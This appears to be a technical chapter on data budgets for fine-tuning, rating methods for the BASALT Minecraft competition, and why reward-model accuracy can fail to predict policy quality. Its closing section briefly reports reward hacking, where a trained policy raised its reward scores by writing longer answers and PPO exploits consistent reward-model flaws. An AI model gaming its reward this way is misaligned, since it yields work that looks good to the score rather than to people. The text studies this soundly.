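The best-known argument for small datasets is *LIMA* (short for "Less Is More for Alignment"), a 2023 paper. Researchers at Meta and several universities trained a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and no comparisons. On 300 test prompts, people found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback 65% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that demonstrations mainly teach it what style to answer in.

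People compared answers from LIMA, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, with answers from GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answers 57% of the time, and preferred LIMA's or had no preference the other 43%. This shows that 1,000 examples can turn a strong pre-trained model into a pleasant assistant, but it doesn't rule out that more examples would have changed the model's skills.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found that models kept improving at particular skills as the number of demonstrations grew. This held at every model size tested, from one to eight billion parameters, with up to 20,000 demonstrations of summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The paper also cites earlier work involving Raghavendra, which found that gains from demonstrations followed a power law.

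Another of their experiments supports LIMA's point about style. A model trained on 10,000 mathematics comparisons still rarely used the step-by-step format they wanted. Replacing 1,000 of these with demonstrations largely fixed this. A thousand good examples is therefore a sensible amount for teaching a format, but a skill such as arithmetic may need many more.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

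Reward models improve slowly with more data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add fewer than four points. Doubling the model's size added 1.8.

Preferences close to an even split take the most data to detect. If people prefer houses with a porch in 70% of otherwise equal pairs, about 20 comparisons will typically put the observed share two standard errors above half. At 60% it takes 92 comparisons, and at 55% it takes 380. Careless answers push the observed share towards half. If a third of annotators click at random, the 70% preference looks like 63%, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 20 to 50.

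Noise also makes training less efficient in simulations. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier labels led to worse and less predictable reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons and added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The reward models followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less closely, and the paper's theory suggests that noisy data need more comparisons before the trend appears. Both studies used random noise, so they provide little evidence about the effects of systematic errors.

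Noise in the test data can also make a curve look flat. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that is right 90% of the time will score 74%, and one that is right 95% of the time will score 77%. The true error rate has halved, but measured accuracy has risen by only three points. Having several people label a small test set may be a better use of money than collecting another thousand training comparisons.

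Adding comparisons can lower a reward model's accuracy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different parts of their dataset and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that measure how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. The table gives accuracy in percent. The comparison counts include ties, which the researchers left out of training.

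| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (older dataset) | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Reward models trained on the complete dataset scored worse on both benchmarks than those trained on the 32,413 comparisons without the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues link this to differences in style. The model trained on the English data was much more likely to score a long wrong answer above a short correct one than the model trained on the multilingual data. Different companies had managed the annotators for the two parts, which may have contributed. A reward model that writes a critique before giving a score handled the mixture better.

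Benchmark accuracy is also only an intermediate goal. Wang and colleagues' multilingual reward model scored higher than their English one on RM-Bench, but the chatbot trained with the English model did much better on Arena Hard, a test with 500 difficult prompts, scoring 87.0 against 69.8. A data-size curve for comparisons should therefore include at least a few points that measure the final policy.

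### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Raghavendra and colleagues studied this choice in over 1,000 training runs on the same four language tasks. They varied the budget from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share of demonstrations from none to all in steps of a quarter, with comparisons making up the rest. They trained on the demonstrations first. For the comparisons, they mainly used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answers without a separate reward model.

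Demonstrations alone worked best below about 1,000 examples, while a growing share of comparisons was better with larger budgets. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics, where putting less than 10% of the budget into them improved results by 15 to 20%. This pattern resembles Larian and colleagues' theoretical result that demonstrations are more informative when feedback is scarce and comparisons are more informative when it is plentiful.

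These results are for demonstrations and comparisons that cost the same. Generating mathematics data with GPT-4o cost the researchers $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They describe this ratio as between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, but those prices give between 1.5 to 1 and 0.75 to 1, so a comparison may cost more than a demonstration. They also simulated ratios between 10 to 1 and 1 to 5, and found that spending more on comparisons after some initial demonstrations was best in most cases, except when the budget was small or demonstrations cost much less than comparisons.

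Comparisons can cost more than demonstrations, as they did in BASALT. A comparison in BEDD cost about twice as much as a recording of a player building a village house and 15 times as much as a recording of a cave search. When prices differ, the share of examples that are demonstrations also differs from the share of the budget spent on them. If a demonstration costs five times as much as a comparison and a quarter of the examples are demonstrations, they take up 62.5% of the budget.

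The experiments have other limits. The models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged two of the four tasks. The comparisons came from fixed datasets instead of the trained model's own answers, so the results probably understate how much fresh comparisons could help. Lambert notes that written demonstrations, unlike comparisons, don't need to come from the current model. A team can therefore buy demonstrations early, train on them, and then spend the rest of its budget on comparisons of the resulting model's answers.

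### Running a pilot

A pilot is a small batch of data that a team collects and trains on before committing the full budget. For the village house, it might consist of 100 recordings by ten contractors, covering every style of village, with a few villages set aside for testing. Recording only one village would be quicker, but the team couldn't see what happens in the others.

For an open-ended task, measuring how performance changes with data size can take many hours of people's time. Three data sizes, with three training runs at each and 50 attempts per run, make 450 attempts. If each lasts up to twelve minutes, people would have to watch up to 90 hours of video, more than BEDD's players took to record all 778 houses. A smaller pilot trains one policy on half of the recordings and another on all of them, and tests each policy 50 times. A difference of less than about 20 percentage points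 between the two could be due to chance.

With so few attempts, the team can learn more from the failures than from the success rate. Someone should watch each failed attempt alongside the most similar demonstrations and note what went wrong.

| What the failures have in common | What to do next |
|---|---|
| They occur in all kinds of villages, and the policy trained on all the recordings makes fewer of them | Record more of the same |
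| They cluster in situations with few recordings, such as one style of village | Record those situations, even if the total stays the same |
| The policy copies something the contractors shouldn't have done, or did in conflicting ways | Rewrite the instructions before recording anything else |
| The policy fails even in the villages it trained on, and doubling the data made no difference | Check the learning method and what the recorder captures |

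The 67 cave searches in BEDD in which the player kept exploring belong in the third row. One more sentence in the instructions might have prevented the problem, whereas another thousand recordings under the same instructions could have included many more such searches.

A pilot for comparisons works similarly. The team trains a reward model, then shows the test pairs where its ranking differs from the annotator's to two or three other people, without revealing the original choice. If they mostly agree with the annotator, the reward model needs more pairs of that kind. If they disagree with each other, the instructions may be unclear or the attempts too similar, and the team should find out which before paying for more labels.

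## Turning comparisons into a ranking of methods

A set of comparisons records which method beat which. To rank the methods, researchers have to turn these records into one score per method, and the ranking can depend on the formula they use.

The simplest score is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a method wins, with a draw usually counting as half a win. It is only fair if all the methods faced equally strong opponents. An agent that beats a random agent 90% of the time may well be worse than one that beats expert humans 40% of the time. BEDD's program searched for informative pairs, which are often closely matched, so strong agents probably faced mostly strong opponents. Its raw win rates are therefore a poor guide to how good the agents are.

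*Elo ratings*, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959, take the opponent's rating into account. The winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. With a typical setting for how many points are transferred, a win against an equally rated opponent earns 12 points, and a win against someone rated 200 points lower earns about 6. Graepel and Herbrich (2006) explain that transferring more points per game gets ratings to the right level faster but lets a single game move them a lot, while transferring fewer keeps ratings stable but can mean they take over 100 games to reach that level. Elo also gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their skill changes. A submitted agent stays the same, so the order in which judges saw the pairs shouldn't matter.

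A *Bradley–Terry fit* avoids this problem by using all the comparisons at once. It uses the same formula as reward model training, but gives each method a single score instead of scoring each attempt. Suppose A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B beats C in 30 of 40. Each result gives odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a score gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, so A's score is about 2.2 above C's. The fit then predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although the two were never compared. It assumes that one score per method is enough to predict every pairing. It also needs a chain of comparisons linking all the methods, and it fails if a method wins every time, because the best-fitting score is then infinite. Adding a few imaginary draws for each method solves both problems, but pulls the scores slightly closer together.

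BASALT used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for matching players on Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, describe each player's skill by a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. They assume that a player's performance varies around that skill from game to game, with a standard deviation of $\beta$, and that the better performance on the day wins. On the usual scale, a new player has a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.33, and $\beta$ is 4.17. A player whose skill is $\beta$ points higher than the opponent's wins 76% of the time. (Moser (2010), in *The Math Behind TrueSkill*, gives about 80%, but the formula gives 76%.)

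Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill to Elo because it reports uncertainty and can handle contests between more than two players. But BASALT's judges compared only two players at a time, and a Bradley–Terry fit can also provide margins of error. TrueSkill's main benefit for BASALT was probably in choosing which pair to judge next. This fits the original tests on the video game Halo 2, where TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner in 32.4% of one-on-one games and Elo in 33.2%, but TrueSkill was much better at identifying closely matched players. Companies may have to use another system anyway, since Microsoft allows only Xbox Live games and non-commercial projects to use TrueSkill, according to the documentation of the TrueSkill Python package.

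### One update, step by step

Suppose two new agents meet, A wins, and draws are impossible. The total uncertainty about the result combines the variation in both performances with the uncertainty about both skills:

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2 = 2(4.17)^2+2(8.33)^2 \approx 173.6, \qquad c\approx 13.2.$$

The winner's mean rises by $(\sigma^2/c)\,v$ and the loser's falls by the same amount. The factor $v$ measures how surprising the result was, and is 0.798 when the two means are equal. The change is therefore

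$$\frac{69.4}{13.2}\times 0.798\approx 4.2,$$

which puts A at 29.2 and B at 20.8. Each agent's variance is multiplied by

$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\times 0.637 = 1-0.4\times 0.637\approx 0.745,$$

so the uncertainty falls from 8.33 to $8.33\times\sqrt{0.745}\approx 7.19$.

If A wins again, its mean rises by only 1.8, because the result was expected. If B wins instead, each mean moves by 5.7, leaving B at 26.5 and A at 23.5, so the more recent winner is three points ahead even though each agent has won once. This happens because TrueSkill processes results one at a time and keeps only a separate mean and uncertainty for each agent, which loses some information from the first comparison about the gap between them. This order effect shrinks as comparisons accumulate. With a finished dataset, researchers can avoid it by fitting all the results together, or measure it by running TrueSkill on the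 same results in several random orders.

Another TrueSkill setting also makes less sense for agents than for people. It adds a little uncertainty to each player's rating before each game, in case their skill has changed, so it should be zero for agents that don't change. With the default settings, the uncertainty of evenly matched players can't fall much below 0.7 or 0.8, however many comparisons are made. Shah and colleagues report a typical uncertainty of about 0.7 for the 2021 agents. If they used the defaults, this figure may largely reflect the setting, and more comparisons would hardly have lowered it.

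### How draws enter

TrueSkill treats a result as a draw when the two performances are within a margin of each other. Herbrich and colleagues set this margin from the share of games that end in draws. For one-on-one games on the usual scale, the margin is 0.7 points if 10% of evenly matched games are draws and 3.4 points if 44% are.

The TrueSkill Python package assumes 10% by default. With that setting, a win between two new players moves them to 29.4 and 20.6, slightly further apart than in the example above, because the winner must have exceeded the margin. A draw leaves both means at 25 but lowers each uncertainty to 6.46. That is a larger reduction than for a win, which gives the direction of the gap but not its size. (Microsoft Research states on its TrueSkill page that a draw between equal players doesn't reduce uncertainty, but the update formula and the package's output both contradict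 this.)

A careless draw can distort the ranking as much as a careless vote for one side, because TrueSkill treats a draw as good evidence that two agents are equally skilled. The draw setting also affects any recalculation of BEDD's ranking. The first win moves each mean by 5.1 points when the margin is set for 44% draws, compared with 4.4 under the default. Milani and colleagues refer readers to their evaluation server's code for details of the procedure.

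When judges can declare a draw, researchers have to decide how to count it. If A has 30 wins, 10 losses and 40 draws against B, its win rate is 75% without the draws and 62.5% if each draw counts as half a win. The first figure describes only the comparisons in which judges saw a difference, and the second describes all of them. A report should give the number of draws so that readers can work out both.

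### Combining four tasks into one score

BASALT's organisers calculated separate TrueSkill ratings for each task, since an agent that is good at finding caves may be bad at building houses. AIcrowd told participants in 2021 that the overall score would combine their z-scores on the four tasks. A z-score is how far a rating is above or below the average, divided by the standard deviation. Using z-scores prevents a task from dominating the overall score just because its ratings are more spread out.

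Shah and colleagues explain why they changed this formula. If all agents behave alike on a task, the spread is tiny, and dividing by it turns tiny differences into large ones. They therefore set a minimum of 1 for the divisor. A rating $x$ on a task with mean $m$ and spread $s$ across the competitors became

$$\frac{x-m}{\max(s,1)},$$

and the overall score was the average over the four tasks.

The village house task shows why the minimum was needed. Its 2021 scores had a spread of only about 0.09, and the best was 0.30 above the worst. On TrueSkill's usual scale, a gap of 0.30 means the best agent would beat the worst 52% of the time. The last column of the table gives approximate averages without the minimum, calculated from the published scores.

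| Team, 2021 | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average | Without the minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KAIROS | -0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | -0.06 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| mina | 0.80 | -0.71 | -0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Cloning baseline | -0.26 | -0.43 | -0.04 | -0.12 | -0.21 | -0.6 |

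Without the minimum, KAIROS would have fallen from first place to fourth, mainly because of tiny differences in the house scores. The minimum was a sensible choice, but it also made the cave and the pen count for less than the waterfall, because their spreads were below 1 too. KAIROS had by far the best waterfall agent and averaged slightly below zero on the other three tasks. The top three teams were each strong on a different task, so their order depended largely on how the formula weighted the tasks.

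### The 2022 results

The organisers used the same formula in 2022. The table shows the top three teams and the four players that the organisers added for reference.

| Player, 2022 | Average | House | Pen | Waterfall | Cave |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | -0.10 | 0.56 |
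| voggite | 0.06 | -0.18 | -0.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Cloning baseline | -0.32 | -0.42 | -0.19 | -0.23 | -0.43 |
| Random agent | -1.35 | -1.16 | -1.14 | -1.29 | -1.80 |

The text of the competition paper gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but GoUp's four scores in the paper's table average 0.73 and add up to 2.91. Milani and colleagues repeat 0.73 in BEDD, so that is the figure to use. The paper doesn't explain the 2.09. GoUp is 2.08 points above the random agent, and normalising over only the 11 teams in the published table would give it about 2.2, so the 2.09 may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

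Three of those 11 teams scored below the cloning baseline, so the paper's separate count of 11 teams above the baselines must be based on something else, perhaps the public leaderboard.

#### Scores from different years

Scores from 2021 and 2022 can't be compared directly, because each is a distance from the average of that year's competitors. The 2021 group contained only the teams and a baseline, while the 2022 scores appear to be normalised over all 17 players, including two expert humans who raised the average and widened the spread. KAIROS won in 2021 with 0.67 and came ninth in 2022 with -0.36, but the difference between those scores doesn't measure a decline in performance. Nor does GoUp's winning score of 0.73 in 2022 show a slight improvement over KAIROS's 2021 result.

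For example, if three agents have ratings of 20, 25 and 30, their mean is 25 and their standard deviation is 4.1, so the best agent scores $5/4.1\approx 1.2$. If two humans, each rated 45, then join, the mean rises to 33 and the standard deviation to 10.3, and that agent's score falls to $-3/10.3\approx -0.3$.

Ranking the 2021 and 2022 agents together would require judges to compare recordings of both on the same tasks and in the same worlds. Unnormalised ratings would not make the two years comparable, since TrueSkill scores have no natural zero either.

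#### What the humans and the random agent add

The humans and the random agent give readers reference points for the scale. Without them, readers would know that GoUp beat the other teams, but not whether it played like an expert or only a little better than an agent pressing keys at random. On average, GoUp was 57% of the way from the random agent to the two humans. The figure was 72% for the waterfall, 65% for the house, 52% for the cave and 39% for the pen, although the pen task has the most checkable requirements.

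These percentages describe positions on the rating scale, not how much of each task the agent completed. They are also less certain at the ends of the scale. In Microsoft Research's example of an eight-player game, the first and last players keep an uncertainty of 5.7, compared with 4.9 for those in the middle, because the results show that the winner is better than the others but don't limit how much better. Similarly, BEDD's judges left little doubt that the humans were ahead of every agent, but the size of the gap is less certain. The humans were experts from the BEDD team, so the results don't show how the agents compare with ordinary players.

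#### What the detailed questions revealed

TrueSkill and Elo do not account for the margin of victory. BEDD's detailed questions provide some of the information missing from the ranking, such as GoUp's tendency to make a waterfall and then choose a poor view of it.

In the cave task, GoUp's agent was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places likely to have caves, but it struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector may have been the weak point. If so, the team could work on the detector and leave the movement alone, which they could not have learned from the cave score of 0.31. No agent outperformed the humans on any of the qualities.

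This analysis used the 394 comparisons between six players: the two humans, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. Each player had about 33 comparisons per task, so a share near one half has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The results are useful for deciding what to investigate, but they are too uncertain to rank agents on single qualities. A judge who liked one player overall may have favoured it on every question.

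The written reasons were less useful for ranking when Milani and colleagues reduced them to positive, neutral or negative sentiment. Reasons were positive in 65% of comparisons involving the baseline and 63% of those involving the random agent, even though the baseline's rating was far higher than the random agent's.

### How many comparisons a ranking needs

Before collecting comparisons, researchers should decide how small a difference they need to detect. Suppose A beats B in a share $p$ of decisive comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two are equal, they need about

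$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

decisive comparisons. The table adds the number of comparisons to collect, including draws, and the cost at BEDD's overall draw rate and prices.

| True win rate | Decisive comparisons | Total comparisons | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 780 | 1,240 | $6,050 |
| 60% | 195 | 310 | $1,510 |
| 70% | 47 | 75 | $365 |

These numbers are about twice those given earlier for detecting people's preferences. With the earlier numbers, a typical result would fall right at the threshold, so about half of studies would miss the effect.

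The table applies to one pair of methods on one task. If BEDD's comparisons were spread evenly, each of its 136 pairs would have only 5.6 comparisons per task, of which about 3.5 would be decisive. If two equal agents had four decisive comparisons, one or the other would win all four by chance one time in eight.

Pooling the results makes up for much of this shortage. Each player took part in about 90 comparisons per task, and results against shared opponents also help to place it in the ranking. If the comparisons are spread evenly across pairs and the players are closely matched, a Bradley–Terry fit to all 17 players' results gives about as much information on any one pair as 30 direct decisive comparisons would. That is enough to detect a true win rate of about 75%, but not one of 60%. Neighbouring teams in the middle of the 2022 table, some of them 0.01 apart, are therefore best treated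 as tied.

Adaptive pairing can help further by avoiding predictable contests. If comparisons were spread evenly, a third of them would involve a human or the random agent. The gain in BEDD may have been modest, however. Comparisons among the six players in the detailed analysis, who included both humans and the random agent, made up 13% of the total, slightly more than the 11% expected from an even spread. This is likely because the program chose pairs to reduce uncertainty, which tends to be greatest for players at the ends of the scale.

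A researcher who tests all 136 pairs on a task at the 5% level should expect to find about seven false differences if all the players are equal. It's better to choose a few important pairs in advance, such as the new method against the baseline and against the best existing system, and to collect enough direct comparisons for those.

### Adding a new method to BEDD's ranking

A new method can join the ranking without anyone judging the 17 existing players again. BEDD includes their recordings and the old answers, along with code for a web page on which judges compare videos. Milani and colleagues describe the components, and a careful procedure would look like this:

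1. Run the new agent on the published test worlds and record it, following the benchmark's rules. BEDD lists 11 worlds per task, while the competition paper mentions 10, so check which ones have recordings of the other players.
2. Load the old comparisons and remove the answers from workers on BEDD's list of rejected judges. Recalculate the ratings of the 17 players and check that they match the published ones.
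3. Add the new agent to the evaluation platform and recruit judges with the same form and at least the same entry requirements. Include some old pairs to check whether the new judges agree with the old ones.
4. Begin with comparisons against the random agent, the cloning baseline, GoUp and a human, to place the new agent roughly. Then let the program choose opponents close to it.
5. Stop at a number of comparisons set in advance. About 90 per task, or 360 in all, would match the existing players and cost around $1,750 at BEDD's average price, compared with nearly $15,000 for the original collection.
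6. Fit the old and new comparisons together. To convert the results to BEDD's scale, use the mean and divisor of the original 17 players, so that the published scores don't shift each time someone adds a method.
7. Report the rating and uncertainty for each task, the wins, losses and draws against each opponent, and the number of judges.

Comparing a new agent with agents that already have ratings helps to rank it quickly. Suppose the new agent starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.33 and beats an established agent that is also at 25 but has an uncertainty of 0.8. Without draws, the new agent's rating rises by 5.4 to 30.4 and its uncertainty falls to 6.3, while the established agent's rating drops by only 0.05. In the earlier example, where both agents were new, the winner gained 4.2.

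Xbox leaderboards sort players by $\mu-3\sigma$, which keeps someone with a few lucky wins from reaching the top. BASALT sorts by the mean $\mu$ alone, so a new method with few comparisons could appear in first place by luck. For this reason, a ranking should show the method's uncertainty next to its score.

### Where one ranking can mislead

People's preferences can run in circles. Suppose judges prefer A's houses to B's for their location, B's to C's for their style, and C's to A's because A damages the village, each time by 70% to 30%. If every pair is compared equally often, Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill would all rate the three agents roughly equal and wrongly predict an even split for each pair. Researchers can detect such circles by comparing each pair's observed results with the predicted ones, but BEDD has too few comparisons per pair for this. Checking one suspected circle with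 preferences this strong would take about 47 decisive comparisons for each of its three pairs.

Circles also make a ranking depend on which other methods are included. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent that it usually beats, and A another that usually beats it. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons for every pair would then put B first and A last, although A still beats B 70% of the time. Without circles, a fitted rating should depend much less on the choice of opponents than a win rate does, but a normalised score always changes with the set of methods compared.

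The formulas also assume that all judges have the same preferences, so two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences produce the same ratings as judges who answer at random. Answers from the same judge also tend to resemble one another, as do demonstrations recorded in the same place. If ten judges each give nine of an agent's 90 comparisons, and the correlation between answers from the same judge is 0.1, the 90 comparisons carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Researchers can get more accurate margins of error by repeatedly sampling judges at random, with replacement, and recalculating the ranking from all the sampled judges' answers.

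More judging can't make up for having few test worlds. If an agent has one recording in each of ten worlds, 90 comparisons show each recording nine times on average. Suppose the agent finds a cave in half of all worlds. In a random sample of ten worlds, the share where it finds one has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and showing the same ten videos to another hundred judges would not reduce that error. Starting both agents in the same spot doesn't remove all the chance variation, because one of them may happen to turn towards the cave. Once each recording has been viewed several times, new worlds are likely to improve the ranking more than new judges.

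## Using a shared dataset to compare methods fairly

A ranking shows which agents did better, but researchers usually want to know which training method is better. They can credit the method for a better result only if everything else was the same. Gavenski, Luck and Rodrigues (2024), in *Imitation Learning Datasets*, point out that researchers often record new data for each technique, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. A shared dataset removes that difference, but other differences can remain.

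According to Milani and colleagues, researchers claimed that many techniques solved an earlier Minecraft task, finding a diamond, but they had often given the agent the full state of the game instead of the screen image, built human knowledge into its actions, or simplified the game. Any of these choices may be reasonable, but a diamond found with such help is weak evidence for the training method. The table lists what a fair comparison has to hold fixed and how BASALT handled each item.

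| Hold fixed | What can go wrong otherwise | BASALT's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One method learns from more or better examples | Shared demonstrations; in 2022, at most 30 MB of other data and public models |
| Inputs | An agent reads the position of a cave from the game's memory | Screen images only |
| Environment and actions | An easier game or ready-made actions do part of the work | No changes to the game; simplified actions only if all compared methods get them |
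| Pretrained model | The gain comes from what a model already knew | VPT supplied to everyone in 2022 |
| Computing | One method trains for far longer | Four days on a fixed machine for all four tasks |
| Human time | One method gets more feedback | Ten hours of feedback during retraining |
| Tuning effort | One method gets fifty attempts and its rival gets one | No limit |
| Test cases | Developers tune their agent to the test | Held-out worlds and human judges |

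### Enforcing the rules

Teams in the BASALT competition had to submit their training code, and the organisers reran the finalists' code within the limits on computing and feedback to check how they had trained their agents. In 2022 the machine had 12 processor cores, 56 GB of memory and one NVIDIA K80 graphics card. If the code needed human feedback, contractors connected to the machine and supplied it. In 2021, Shah and colleagues required an interface that a person could learn to use in 30 minutes. They were ready to disqualify any team whose retrained agent behaved very differently from the one it had submitted, but no retrained agent did.

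Any fixed budget favours some methods over others. Ten hours is enough for about 110 comparisons of whole attempts at the average speed of BEDD's judges, or 28 per task. It is enough for 7,200 comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds, which took Christiano and colleagues' annotators up to five seconds each to judge. Similarly, a limit based on a K80, already an old card in 2022, disadvantages methods that fine-tune VPT, because the model's size makes it hard to fine-tune. A method that lost under these limits might win with ten times the computing, so it helps to report results at more than one budget.

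The competition kept its test worlds secret as a safeguard, but BEDD has since listed them so that new agents can be tested in the same ones. Researchers can now tune an agent to those worlds, either deliberately or by checking its progress there too often. To avoid this, they could generate new Minecraft worlds and run both old and new agents in them, using the code that the top three teams of 2022 published.

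The rule about actions is also hard to apply to BEDD's existing ranking. GoUp's agent had ready-made routines for building a whole wall, while the cloning baseline had to choose every key press. Beating GoUp therefore shows that one complete system is better than another. To learn whether a new training method helps, researchers need to train a baseline themselves, with the same actions, pretrained model and effort.

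### When the winner misses the point

The organisers of the 2022 competition wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, but GoUp won by mostly avoiding them, which the rules allowed. Its programmers noticed that every task involved walking around, finding a target and then doing something there. They fine-tuned VPT for walking and used image detectors and scripts for most of the rest. Labelling the nearly 26,000 pictures for the detectors would take about 36 hours at five seconds each. The ten-hour limit covered feedback given during retraining, so this earlier work apparently did not count.

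The KAIROS team entered both competitions with very different approaches. In 2021 it won with a system much like GoUp's, combining scripts, a navigation policy trained by imitation and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. In 2022 it followed the organisers' intent. People compared videos of the agent's attempts during training, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent learned from both the reward model and the demonstrations. KAIROS came ninth, just below the cloning baseline, but won a research prize. KABasalt also set out to train a reward model on people's preferences. It came last of the 11 teams in the published table, but two of the five advisers chose it for their research prizes.

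These placings are poor evidence that scripts work better than human feedback in general. The teams had four months, and KABasalt spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software, so its low score may be due more to unfinished engineering than to the idea. Interesting research can also score well. UniTeam came second and won the other two research prizes with an agent that searches the demonstrations for a similar situation and copies what the player did.

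Milani and colleagues explain that competitions of this kind usually leave some way to score well without following the organisers' intent. Organisers can ban unwanted methods, as earlier Minecraft competitions did, but then they have to check every entry and keep clarifying which methods are allowed. BASALT instead allowed any method and paid extra for interesting research. Shah and colleagues had found that this made the rules easy to understand, since any way of completing the task counted as progress. But first place paid $7,000 and a research prize $1,000, so a team interested in the money had good reason to write scripts. Milani and colleagues recommend that future competitions provide a wider range of baselines, so that teams can start from working examples of the intended approach.

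Another remedy would be to add a hidden task. Shah and colleagues hoped that scoring agents on four tasks would discourage hard-coding, but they let teams write different training code for each task. Organisers could announce a fifth task after the deadline and run each team's code on new demonstrations and a few hours of feedback. Scripts for building walls would be little help in digging a canal, for example. The main drawback is that today's methods might all fail the new task, in which case most comparisons between them would be draws.

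### Accurate reward models that do not improve behaviour

A comparison can hold everything else fixed and still measure the wrong thing. Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare reward models by how accurately they predict which attempt was preferred. This accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a reward model will improve an agent. In 2021, a team called NotYourRL built a reward model that was over 80% accurate on automatic labels, which the team used because it was short of time, but the model did not visibly improve the team's agent.

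A reward model can score well on such labels while learning almost nothing about the task. Suppose 60% of the test pairs put a human's clip against an agent's, and the reward model always recognises the human by their steadier camera. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

$$60\% + \frac{40\%}{2} = 80\%.$$

During training, however, the reward model has to distinguish the agent's better attempts from its worse ones, which it cannot do reliably. Shah and colleagues expect that real human feedback would have helped. NotYourRL still won a prize for creative research.

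Accuracy can mislead even when the labels are sound. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers first tested 113 reward models in *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the chosen answers did on other tests.

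They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy writes new answers and learns from the scores they receive. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Several of the highest-scoring reward models led to much worse policies. These reward models had been built on a different model from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts.

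Best-of-N results are easier to predict because the language model stays the same and the reward model only chooses among its ordinary answers. PPO changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score, so one consistent flaw in the reward model can do more damage than many random mistakes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found that accuracy on the original RewardBench predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results, and that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

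Several later studies help to explain the gap:

- **Different prompts.** In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted improvement far better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which had a negative correlation with it. Another reward model measured the improvement, not people, but the pattern also appeared with a second one.
- **Exploitable flaws.** *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a reward model of 7 billion parameters raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with one of 72 billion. Such weaknesses mattered more than RewardBench scores.
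- **Stopping time.** *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reason in writing before they judge. The policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had 542. The winner depended on when the researchers stopped.

A weak correlation may also come from comparing reward models that are too similar. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark had a correlation of only 0.366 with the results of training, but all the accuracies lay between about 73% and 76%. A standard formula shows how much a narrow range matters. If a correlation is $r$ over a wide range, and the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction $k$ of what it was, the correlation becomes

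$$\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}.$$

With $r=0.87$ and $k=0.2$, this is about 0.33. A benchmark can therefore separate good reward models from bad ones and still be little help in choosing among the best.

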